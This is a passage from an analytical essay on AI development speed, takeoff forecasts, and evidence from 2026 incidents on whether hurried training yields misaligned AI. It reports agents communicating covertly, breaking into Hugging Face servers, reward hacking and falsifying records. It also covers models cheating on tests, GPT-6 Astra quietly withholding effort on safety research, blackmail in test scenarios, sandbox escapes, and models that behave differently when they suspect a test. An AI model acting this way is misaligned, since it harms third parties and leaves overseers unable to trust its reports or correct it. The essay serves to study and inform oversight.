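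The examples of restraint don't show how a company would behave if safety required much greater sacrifices. The delays to Mythos and to Anthropic's next training run lasted about two months or less. No company has yet had to choose between keeping its place at the front and delaying for more than a year, which Kokotajlo thinks alignment would probably require.

Better data could separate competition from the other explanations. If companies published when each model finished training, when testers first received it and when it went on sale, researchers could check whether tests end sooner after a rival launches a strong model. They would have to compare models of similar importance from the same company, and adjust for automation by counting the hours and computing power spent on each test. A record of each time safety staff asked for a delay, with the answer and the reasons, would be more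 direct evidence, because it would show how often managers refused and whether they refused more often when a competitor was close.

Companies keep most of this private, though some of it may become public. California's suit could force OpenAI to hand over internal documents, and the audits in Illinois will begin in 2028. The incident reports required by California and New York should eventually allow comparisons between companies. But a rise in reported incidents may at first mean only that developers have started looking for them.

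## How fast AI could speed up AI research, and how much time a lead gives

Anthropic has postponed its next training run, which will set the work back by at least six weeks. How much a rival can do in that time depends on how fast AI is improving, and AI now does part of the research that improves it. If this makes progress much faster, each week that a developer pauses to investigate a suspicious model will put it further behind its rivals than it would at today's pace.

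### The feedback loop and what could damp it

To improve its algorithms, an AI company has to think of an idea, program an experiment, run it on a limited number of chips and interpret the result. With AI's help, the company finds better algorithms sooner. These algorithms let the same chips train and run more capable AI, which helps more with the next round of research. An intelligence explosion is a rapid gain in capability from this feedback loop.

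Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends partly on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling of algorithmic efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the company can run. Suppose each doubling also takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before. Twice as many researchers would then have 1.5 times as much work, so each doubling would take 0.75 times as long as the last. If the first doubling took 6 months, the next would take 4.5 and the one after about 3.4. All later doublings would happen within 24 months of the start (6 ÷ (1 − 0.75)), though physical limits would end the process at some point. If each doubling instead needed three times as much research as the last, it would take 1.5 times as long, and progress would slow.

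This example leaves out the chips needed for experiments. Economists often simplify by treating research output as proportional to √(labour × computing power). Twice as many researchers sharing the same chips then produce only 1.41 times as much research. The next doubling, which needs 1.5 times as much research, now takes 1.06 times as long as the last one, so progress slows slightly instead of accelerating. Better algorithms can also reduce the computing power experiments need, which helps if small experiments still predict the results of a full-sized training run.

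A company short of chips has to choose its experiments well, a skill AI researchers call research taste. An AI could program faster than anyone and still waste the chips on uninformative experiments if its taste were poor. If it had better taste than any human, it could get much more from the same chips.

Training also adds a delay, because a better algorithm improves a company's AI only after the company has trained a new model with it. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added this delay to the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, which lowered the forecast probability of very fast takeoffs.

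Nobody has observed a company with far more research talent than its chips can support. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, calls this one of the biggest blank spots in his thinking. He writes that self-improvement "could go vertical" or might fizzle out for lack of computing power.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models and records of training and computing power, and held about 15 interviews with key employees.

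METR's main measure was an index that combines a model's scores on many capability tests. Since October 2025, the index scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

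Part of the acceleration is visible only in models the public has not seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three such models, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic had estimated a 1.7-fold speedup without counting the newest models.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. The AI mostly assisted human researchers. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised the findings in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

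In informal polls, Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this very weak evidence because people answered quickly and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

Experiments also give reasons for caution. In early 2025, METR found that experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. METR (2026) later estimated that some of the same programmers were 18% faster with AI (interval: 38% faster to 9% slower). Programmers who expected AI to help them most were less willing to take part, so the true gain was probably larger.

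Even a 12-fold gain would be compatible with METR's estimate. By the square-root formula, 12 times as much labour on the same chips produces about 3.5 times as much research. If better algorithms normally account for half of AI progress and growing computing power for the other half, overall progress would be about 2.2 times as fast.

Progress can double in speed without AI doing the research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capability index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, when AI contributed little to research. The change roughly coincided with models that reason at length before answering and with more reinforcement learning. That gain came from a new method, and Anthropic may have found others. Since METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, the recent acceleration is in addition to the earlier one, unless Anthropic was late to adopt the new methods. METR warned that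 Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that its index favours tasks with checkable answers. However, there is evidence that some growth rates have risen again recently, which suggests that the acceleration is real.

METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more data. Outsiders cannot check its reasoning because Anthropic redacted that analysis and most of the evidence METR had found most informative (Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the report's explanation). McCandlish said that revealing what drives the speedup would show other developers how to go faster. The redactions are not evidence that METR exaggerated, since it was free to publish its overall conclusions.

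The company had earlier given a milder public account in its August risk report, describing AI research as significantly faster with AI help but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR, which had also read a private version, judged that the public one understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Around the time of METR's report, Anthropic warned in a securities filing that it "may imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress (quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #193*).

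### How the AI 2027 authors' forecasts have moved

AI 2027, published in April 2025, gave 2027 as the single most likely year for AI that could do all of a company's programming, though its median estimates were later. These dates came partly from extrapolating METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete to the point where AI could do a programmer's work.

In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a critique of the model behind these dates. One version of the model assumed that each doubling of task length would take 10% less time than the one before, which makes task length infinite on a fixed date. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, that date is 45 months away (4.5 ÷ 0.1), whatever the starting length.

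The starting point therefore matters much less than it should. The curve takes about 28 months to go from tasks of 15 minutes to tasks of one working month (167 hours), and about 42 months if it starts from tasks of 15 milliseconds, which are 60,000 times shorter. With a constant doubling time, the lower starting point would add almost six years instead of 14 months. titotal argued that the team had given too little reason for choosing this curve and that the curve fitted past data poorly.

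Lifland accepted several of the criticisms, and the team corrected its work. He still defended growth faster than exponential, arguing that an AI that could match people at tasks of any length would have no maximum task length, so the doublings would have to speed up at some stage. That is a good argument that they speed up eventually, but it does not show when they start to or how sharply. By August 2026 Lifland and colleagues were listing disagreement over the curve's shape among the method's "huge weaknesses", and had added two other methods.

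*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) replaced the team's original model. The first three rows below are for an Automated Coder, AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for programming. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), a harder milestone, is AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI.

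| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | Probably in 2027 | Probably in 2027 |

The spring revision, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), followed new METR data. Both men now thought that task length was doubling every four to four and a half months, rather than every five and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the task length an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

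One of the new August methods extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated the present speedup at 2, where 1 means no speedup. He expected the amount above 1 to double every five months, and an Automated Coder to correspond to a speedup of 20. Growing that amount from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. If the present speedup were 1.2, the same calculation would give May 2029. Lifland's 80% range was much wider than that one-year difference, running from June 2027 to October 2070.

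METR's report then led the team to make its largest revision yet. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from METR's figures, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI was speeding up AI progress to 1.7 times its normal speed. They probably reached 1.7 by noting that a speed of 1.9 is 0.9 above normal and taking 80% of that increase, which is about 0.7. The same calculation gives 1.4 at the bottom of METR's confidence interval and 2.4 at the top, before allowing for uncertainty about the 80%.

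They put this five months ahead of AI 2027, but the comparison depends on how one converts the figures. The scenario's progress multiplier leaves out growth in computing power, so an overall speedup of 1.7 corresponds to a multiplier of about 2.4. That is between Agent-1's 1.5 in early 2026 and Agent-2's 3 in January 2027. By this rougher measure, actual progress is close to the scenario's schedule.

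In August, the team had put the chance of a speedup this large by November below 4%, even in Kokotajlo's version of the forecast. In response, they tried several simple extrapolations. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line gives a SAR between July and September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research it has automated gives late 2027, and extending employees' own reports of their speedup gives mid-2028. The team also kept the old model but looked only at runs that matched the 1.7 speedup, and the median date in those runs was February 2027.

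The agreement among these results is less impressive than it seems, because most of the methods depend on data from one company over about a year. The February date is the weakest result, since it comes from the small share of runs that happened to match, in a model whose authors could not work out why it had been wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are treating a possibility as the baseline. In February 2026, before the new evidence, Thomas Kwa of METR published a simpler version of the team's model that put 99% automation of AI research in about 2032, according to METR's *Notes*.

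### Why others expect a slower takeoff

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast in late November. Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion in the next three years at 10 to 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation of work is 2040.

They disagree mostly about what happens when AI research has to rely on a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. An explosion requires AI to find many successive ways to use those resources more efficiently before the easy gains run out. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too thin. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, and he expects today's weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, to disappear fairly quickly after that. A doubling of Anthropic's pace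 fits either view, since it could be an early stage of an explosion or a gain that soon levels off.

Benchmark scores may also overstate how useful AI is for research, which gives Erdil some support. In March 2026 METR reported that software maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the code by recent AI agents that had passed the automatic tests in a common programming benchmark. If people have to repair code that passes the tests, AI speeds up research less than its scores suggest. But Anthropic now uses stronger models than those agents, so the gap may be smaller today.

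Unreliability is a particular handicap for AI agents in long projects. If a project consists of five tasks in a row and failures are independent, an agent that succeeds at half of its tasks completes the project only about 3% of the time, and one that succeeds at a quarter completes it 0.1% of the time. This suggests that automation could arrive suddenly, because an agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks would finish 59% of projects. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express.

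### Christiano's warning

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano is among those most worried about speed. He helped invent the method of training models on human feedback and was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency until 2026. In lectures published in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and some risk within 6 to 12 months. He would put the chance of a takeover at about 50% if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could.

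Introducing his interview with Paul Christiano, Dwarkesh Patel summarized Christiano's estimate as a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes both this summary and Christiano's own looser phrase, "a reasonable chance". Christiano stresses that no model or record of similar events supports any particular number.

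Part of his case rests on mathematics, where he thinks AI brought about more advances in October 2026 than the previous decade had. He asks what would happen if AI research went the same way. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he considers the two fields much alike, but AI research messier and more limited by computing power. That limit is important because checking a proof takes little computing power, while testing a new training method at full scale may take weeks on very expensive chips. But companies are putting much more money and effort into automating AI research than anyone put into mathematics.

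### What a two-month lead buys

A two-month lead lets the leading developer stop for two months before its rival catches up. How much progress it gives up by stopping depends on how fast both are moving. Suppose both have the same progress multiplier throughout. An "ordinary month" is the algorithmic progress a developer would make in a month without AI help.

| Progress multiplier | Ordinary months of progress in a lead of two calendar months | Calendar length of a lead worth two ordinary months |
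|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 months |
| 2 | 4 | 1 month |
| 50 | 100 | About 29 hours |

The middle column shows why a developer would be reluctant to pause when AI is greatly speeding up research. At a multiplier of 50, a pause that uses up the lead forfeits 100 months, or more than eight years, of ordinary progress. In practice the gap would be smaller, because a rival with weaker AI would start with a lower multiplier and speed up as it caught up. If growth in computing power accounts for half of progress, the 100 months also falls to about 51.

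The last column matters if a rival starts just behind in capability, for instance because it stole a slightly older model. A gap that would once have taken two months to close could then take little more than a day. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a SAR built in the near future, and perhaps its weights.

Speeding up AI research does not make people work faster. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks, which is longer than a two-month lead. A company that continued its research at a multiplier of 50 during those 11 weeks would make more than ten years of ordinary algorithmic progress, and the assessors' findings would describe models it had long since replaced. At a multiplier of 2, it would make about five months of progress.

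A leader could slow down without stopping. If a rival were 100 ordinary months of progress behind and still moving at 50 times the ordinary pace, a leader that slowed to 20 times the ordinary pace would stay ahead for 3.3 months (100 ÷ 30). The leader would make 67 ordinary months of progress in that time, so it would have to check a series of much more capable models as well as the one that worried it.

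AI might speed up safety research too. At a multiplier of 50, two months could in principle yield 100 months of alignment work. The company would have to trust the AI doing the work, and in AI 2027 that AI is Agent-4, the system under suspicion. It could use an older, more trusted model instead, but that model would work more slowly and might miss what the newer one was hiding.

### Measurements that could settle the dispute

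The simplest test is whether progress keeps speeding up. If AI is on course to automate AI research in 2027, the growth rate of Anthropic's capability scores should rise well above 1.9 times the old rate during the year. If it stayed near 2 times or fell back, that would support Erdil's view. The comparison should include unreleased models, use tests chosen in advance and cover more than one company. A threefold acceleration would be a useful threshold, since METR (2025) has run a forecasting study on one happening before 2029. Benchmark scores alone could mislead, so people should also check whether the agents' work is good enough to use. Developers should report how often their agents complete tasks that take people days or weeks.

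Companies could also measure AI's contribution directly. They could randomly assign half their research teams to use a model from a few months earlier for a month, then compare what each team achieved. Because employers can assign people to groups, this would avoid the dropouts that spoiled METR's experiment with volunteer programmers. Competition discourages such a trial because half the teams would have worse tools.

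A similar experiment could show how much chips limit research. Some teams would get twice as much AI labour and others twice as many chips for experiments. If the extra labour helped about as much as the extra chips, Kokotajlo's view would look stronger, and if it hardly helped, Erdil's would. To test research taste, a company could have AI and its senior scientists separately rank the same proposed experiments, then run them all and see whose top-ranked experiments turned out best.

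McCandlish said Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis of its pace within weeks of METR's report. To change many minds, Anthropic would need to reveal more than METR could, particularly about bottlenecks. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress obtain the unredacted METR report, by subpoena if necessary, which would let officials examine the evidence without disclosing it to Anthropic's competitors.

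## Whether hurried training produces misaligned AI, and whether it would be noticed

Faster AI research leaves a developer less time to examine each model before using it to build the next. The danger depends on what hurried training produces. In the scenario *AI 2027*, heavy reinforcement learning on long tasks turns a helpful assistant into Agent-4, which deliberately deceives its developer. Companies used this kind of training heavily in 2026, and some of their models misbehaved in ways that allow a partial test of the scenario.

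### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of 898 tasks in which an AI has to turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart. On 8 July one of them, which had concluded that its task was impossible, found a way to leave messages for the others. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which two METR staff and a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production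 servers and took full control of at least one machine.

The agents' main aim was to pass the test. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 wanted information about how OpenAI scored their work, 89 hoped to find a solution or records of earlier attempts, and 21 wanted to help their fellow agents. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without doing it. They held back because they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and disqualify them. Hundreds of agents broke into another company's servers to get around this check, which OpenAI was not running.

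The agents spent much of their effort on deceiving this imaginary scorer. At least a fifth of the agents METR studied showed a clear interest in tampering with their records, and about 7% of the records contained falsified results, all of them small trials. There was little sign that the agents wanted to deceive people, but at most six considered alerting a human, and none did. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task or unethical. One refused to take part, while another wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

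The investigators had too many records to read by hand, so they relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. Sol was also one of the models under investigation and was responsible for roughly 5% of the activity (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). METR acknowledged that it would have struggled to tell if Sol had misled it. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people is therefore less certain than the counts of agents and messages.

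Much of the evidence suggests over-eager task completion. OpenAI said in its technical report on the incident that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the longer OpenAI let them work. In a test the company built afterwards, the model broke into off-limits systems less than a hundredth as often when it ran with the instructions and software that customers get.

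Over-eagerness explains only some of the agents' behavior. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the others. One reasoned that it was rational to sacrifice itself because it already had almost no chance of passing. Agents also took orders from one another and sometimes treated the message board as an authority that could permit or forbid an action. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it thinks this habit spread to situations where nobody had asked them to cooperate.

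The agents were misaligned by the definition used here, since OpenAI had tried to give them different dispositions. They were more like Agent-3 in *AI 2027*, which tries to look good to its developer and has no larger plan, than like Agent-4. This is only somewhat reassuring, because they did serious damage even without a larger plan. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), a personal account by one of the investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one people will get.

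### What the training had rewarded

After the attack, OpenAI reviewed the written reasoning from millions of past training and test runs. It found that reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the task as intended, had become more common during the training runs that produced the agents. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it gained access to the original and copied it. Another had to give a social media post a particular time but had no tool for doing so, so it took control of the whole computer and changed the time. Both got the reward. Over one training run, unauthorised communication between agents stayed about as frequent, but serious cases, such as sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

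The examples of goal misspecification in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* came from small systems, whereas these examples came from a frontier developer's own models. They support *AI 2027*'s claim that rewarding results on difficult tasks can teach a model to break rules, but not the later step in its story, where the model acquires lasting aims of its own and works against the company to achieve them.

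The UK AI Security Institute tested five models on cybersecurity tasks with explicit rules, and all five tried to cheat without any prompting, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The institute found no clear link between cheating and capability, and concluded that training methods, including alignment training, made a substantial difference. The automated monitor may have missed some cases, so the true rates could be higher. When asked afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

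### Poor work on safety research

In August 2026, OpenAI's staff noticed behavior closer to Agent-4's. When they used GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, for safety research, it abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that did not exist. One project, an evaluation of how models sabotage work, made no progress for days until the researcher switched to another model.

OpenAI then built pairs of programming tasks from technically identical code, changing only the names, comments and documentation so that one version looked like safety research and the other like capabilities research. In results published on 4 November, Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden grading checklist in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. GPT-5.6 Sol, released two months before Astra, scored nearly the same on both.

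The difference appears to involve ethical doubts. Leaving out the runs in which Astra openly refused reduced the gap from 6 percentage points to 5, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*. Leaving out those in which it wrote that it would quietly withhold help reduced the gap to 4.7 points. The gap shrank to 0.75 points only when OpenAI also removed every run containing even brief ethical doubt. This correlation cannot prove that the doubts caused the poor work, because the runs were sorted after the event.

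The pattern also appeared in everyday use. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra explicitly decided to withhold help without telling the user in 0.25% of employees' safety requests and 0.11% of their capabilities requests. These rates are low, but they include only cases where Astra wrote the decision down, which it usually did not do in the experiment.

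In the scenario, Agent-4's quietly poor safety research improves when staff add random noise to the model. OpenAI got a somewhat similar result when it subtracted from the finished Astra model the weight changes that one set of training examples had made. Astra then did better on the safety tasks and the gap disappeared. The model evidently could do the work, although OpenAI could not establish that those examples had caused the problem.

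Astra's motive seems to differ from Agent-4's. Agent-4 sabotages research that might expose it, whereas OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically trying to hide its abilities or obstruct safety research. Marcus Williams of OpenAI suggested a simpler explanation, that Astra considers the tasks dubious but avoids refusing openly. Some of the tasks did look dubious, such as training a model to evade monitoring. Instructions to be careful made the gap 50% larger, as one would expect from an over-cautious model.

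OpenAI could test this explanation further by comparing how the model does on two kinds of safety research. The first looks harmful but doesn't threaten the model, such as writing attacks on an unrelated system. The second looks harmless but could expose the model, such as improving the tools that read its internal state. An over-cautious model should do worse on the first kind, and a model protecting itself should do worse on the second.

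Whatever the model's motive, a team could abandon a good safety method because the model tested it badly. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher quoted by Mowshowitz, thought that an aligned model would have told the user it did not want to help. Training may have contributed by rewarding the wrong response. The gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning, and in some tests one automated grader scored quiet withholding higher than either open refusal or full help. OpenAI has not confirmed that this grader was responsible.

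### Evidence that alignment work helps

Anthropic has had more success with some of its alignment training. In 2025 it found that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this behaviour in Anthropic's own models mainly to gaps in safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations, whereas the tests gave the model tools and let it act.

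Researchers compared several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, using tests in which it had the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount | Misaligned behaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Better examples, in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
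| More of the better examples | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising people on their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The last result is the most encouraging because the training was so unlike the tests. The model learned from conversations about other people's choices and then behaved better when it had to choose for itself. It also did better in a broader audit than the models trained on situations like those in the tests. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

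Kutasov and colleagues found that these improvements survived later reinforcement learning, which counts against *AI 2027*'s expectation that such training wears good character away. OpenAI's agents became worse during reinforcement learning, so the effect probably depends on what the training rewards. The Anthropic experiments also used far less training on long tasks than Agent-4 receives. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes AI agents developing alignment training themselves. The company calls the results early positive signals and says it did not test whether the gains last through extensive further training.

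*Teaching Claude Why* also shows how a developer in a hurry could fool itself. A quick way to fix bad behavior in a test is to train the model on similar situations. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which then almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training. OpenBrain fools itself in this way in the race ending, when quick fixes remove the warning signs but leave Agent-4 misaligned.

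The better remedy needed less data, so the main requirement was researchers' time to discover it. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found another method that was not obvious in advance, which was to train models on documents about their intended values before the usual alignment training. Two models given identical alignment training could then end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on.

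Anthropic's newest models also break fewer rules. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to confine the model, Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside in 39% of scenarios, and the more capable Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

OpenAI reported an even larger improvement after the Hugging Face attack. It took some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and added a second answer that the model could reach only by going outside the area it had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. But the UK AI Security Institute got the opposite result when it simulated an environment in which a model could attack third parties outside its assigned task.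 Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that Astra completed such an attack far more often than Sol.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeded its authorised target in OpenAI's test | 48% | 0% |
| Completed an unauthorised attack in the UK institute's simulation | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Shortfall on safety research compared with matched capabilities work | About 0 points | 6 points |

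Astra's violations in the UK test fell substantially when the instructions said that anything not listed was off limits. This suggests it had learned to obey explicit boundaries better than to infer unstated ones. Anyone who saw only the first row would have concluded that OpenAI had solved the problem.

### Models that suspect a test

A model may also do well on a test because it has recognised that it is being tested. Anthropic says that Mythos 5.2 states that it suspects a test more often than other recent Claude models do, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. In one test by a UK government institute, a pre-release version considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

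Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of runs and breaks the rules in 3.1% of all runs. In the worst case, it breaks them only when it does not suspect a test, so it breaks them in 78% of those runs (3.1 ÷ 4). If suspicion makes no difference, the rate in those runs is 3.1%. The overall score alone cannot distinguish between these cases. The 96% and 3.1% figures come from different tests of Mythos 5.2, so neither result is an estimate of how often it breaks the rules when it does not suspect a test.

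OpenAI's models have the same problem. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access to GPT-6 Astra, concluded that the model's awareness of testing made its results less informative, according to Transformer's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra, launched on Thursday, is "the world's most intelligent and aligned model"*. The LessWrong post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* gives this awareness as one reason to doubt the 0% result in the test based on ExploitGym. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of awareness but got similar scores on most alignment tests.

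Models do not always behave better when they suspect they are being tested. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were taking a test and broke the rules to pass it. Researchers would learn more by varying how strongly a model suspects a test and measuring how its behaviour changes. For example, they could replay records of real work, or tell the model whether the setting is real, truthfully in some runs and falsely in others. If its behaviour barely changed, its scores would be more trustworthy.

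Jack Lindsey, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This fits the finding in *Teaching Claude Why* that training directly on test-like situations failed, but it is harder to reconcile with the finding that training on ethical advice worked. Perhaps some training generalises but most does not, in which case a developer needs time to find out which does.

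Staff who cannot rely on tests have to watch what models do in use. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK institute, found that models are becoming harder to monitor.

OpenAI has become quicker at noticing obvious misconduct. In July its own alerts led it to the Hugging Face attack about a week after the attack ended. On 20 September a model in training reached a public chatbot although it was supposed to work offline. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. But monitors did not flag most of Astra's poor safety research as misalignment, and OpenAI found out because frustrated employees compared Astra with another model. A company that had already handed most research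 to AI might have had no one to notice the problem.

### From present models to much stronger ones

On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2026, Ege Erdil, the Google DeepMind researcher who expects slower progress, considered the good behaviour of present models meaningful evidence that developers can keep far stronger ones aligned. Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed because he did not think evidence from present models could be extended to models that much stronger.

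Several results favour Erdil's view. Mythos 5.2 did not break out of its sandbox more often than Mythos 5, and the UK institute did not find that more capable models cheat more. Both results count against the idea that misbehaviour inevitably grows with capability. Developers also learn from each generation of models. Kutasov and colleagues identified a gap in the training of one family of models, and Anthropic used the findings in later ones. Developers could get a long way without a complete theory of alignment by taking modest steps and making corrections after each one.

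Kokotajlo's doubts fit what he had told Rodriguez and Cox about AIs being redesigned on the way to superintelligence and about AIs hiding their failures. If he is right, lessons about one design may not apply to the next. Current models have also had few opportunities to gain lasting power, so their restraint is weak evidence of what they would do if they had such an opportunity.

The move from Sol to Astra gives Kokotajlo's argument some support. Sol did equally good work on safety and capabilities research, but Astra, one generation later, did not. At Astra's launch, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that "progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment" (quoted in Bensinger (2026), *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*). But bad behaviour did not carry over reliably either, since Astra corrected Sol's worst result in OpenAI's own test. Recent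 models have been inconsistent, which weakens confident predictions in either direction.

Researchers could test how far ahead such predictions hold by using the behaviour of existing models to forecast how often later ones will cheat, withhold work or exceed their permissions. If forecasts made three generations ahead were nearly as accurate as those made one generation ahead, Erdil's position would be stronger. If errors grew quickly with each generation, developers would have little reason to trust a model much more capable than any they had studied. Even accurate forecasts would not cover how a model behaves when it could take control and keep it, because no model has yet been in that position.

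### How much is due to haste

No company has trained the same frontier model both quickly and slowly, so nobody knows what share of these failures is due to haste. But we can still ask what would have prevented each one.

Ordinary care might have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. Before giving agents days to work on its tasks, OpenAI could have removed the ones no model had solved. It already monitored the reasoning of its internal coding agents but had paid less attention to research runs. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke in.

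OpenAI had warnings. An internal team saw models reaching the open internet in late May, and an alert in June did not stop the evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI paused several evaluations, made repairs and approved a restart on 7 July. By the next afternoon, agents had found another way to communicate.

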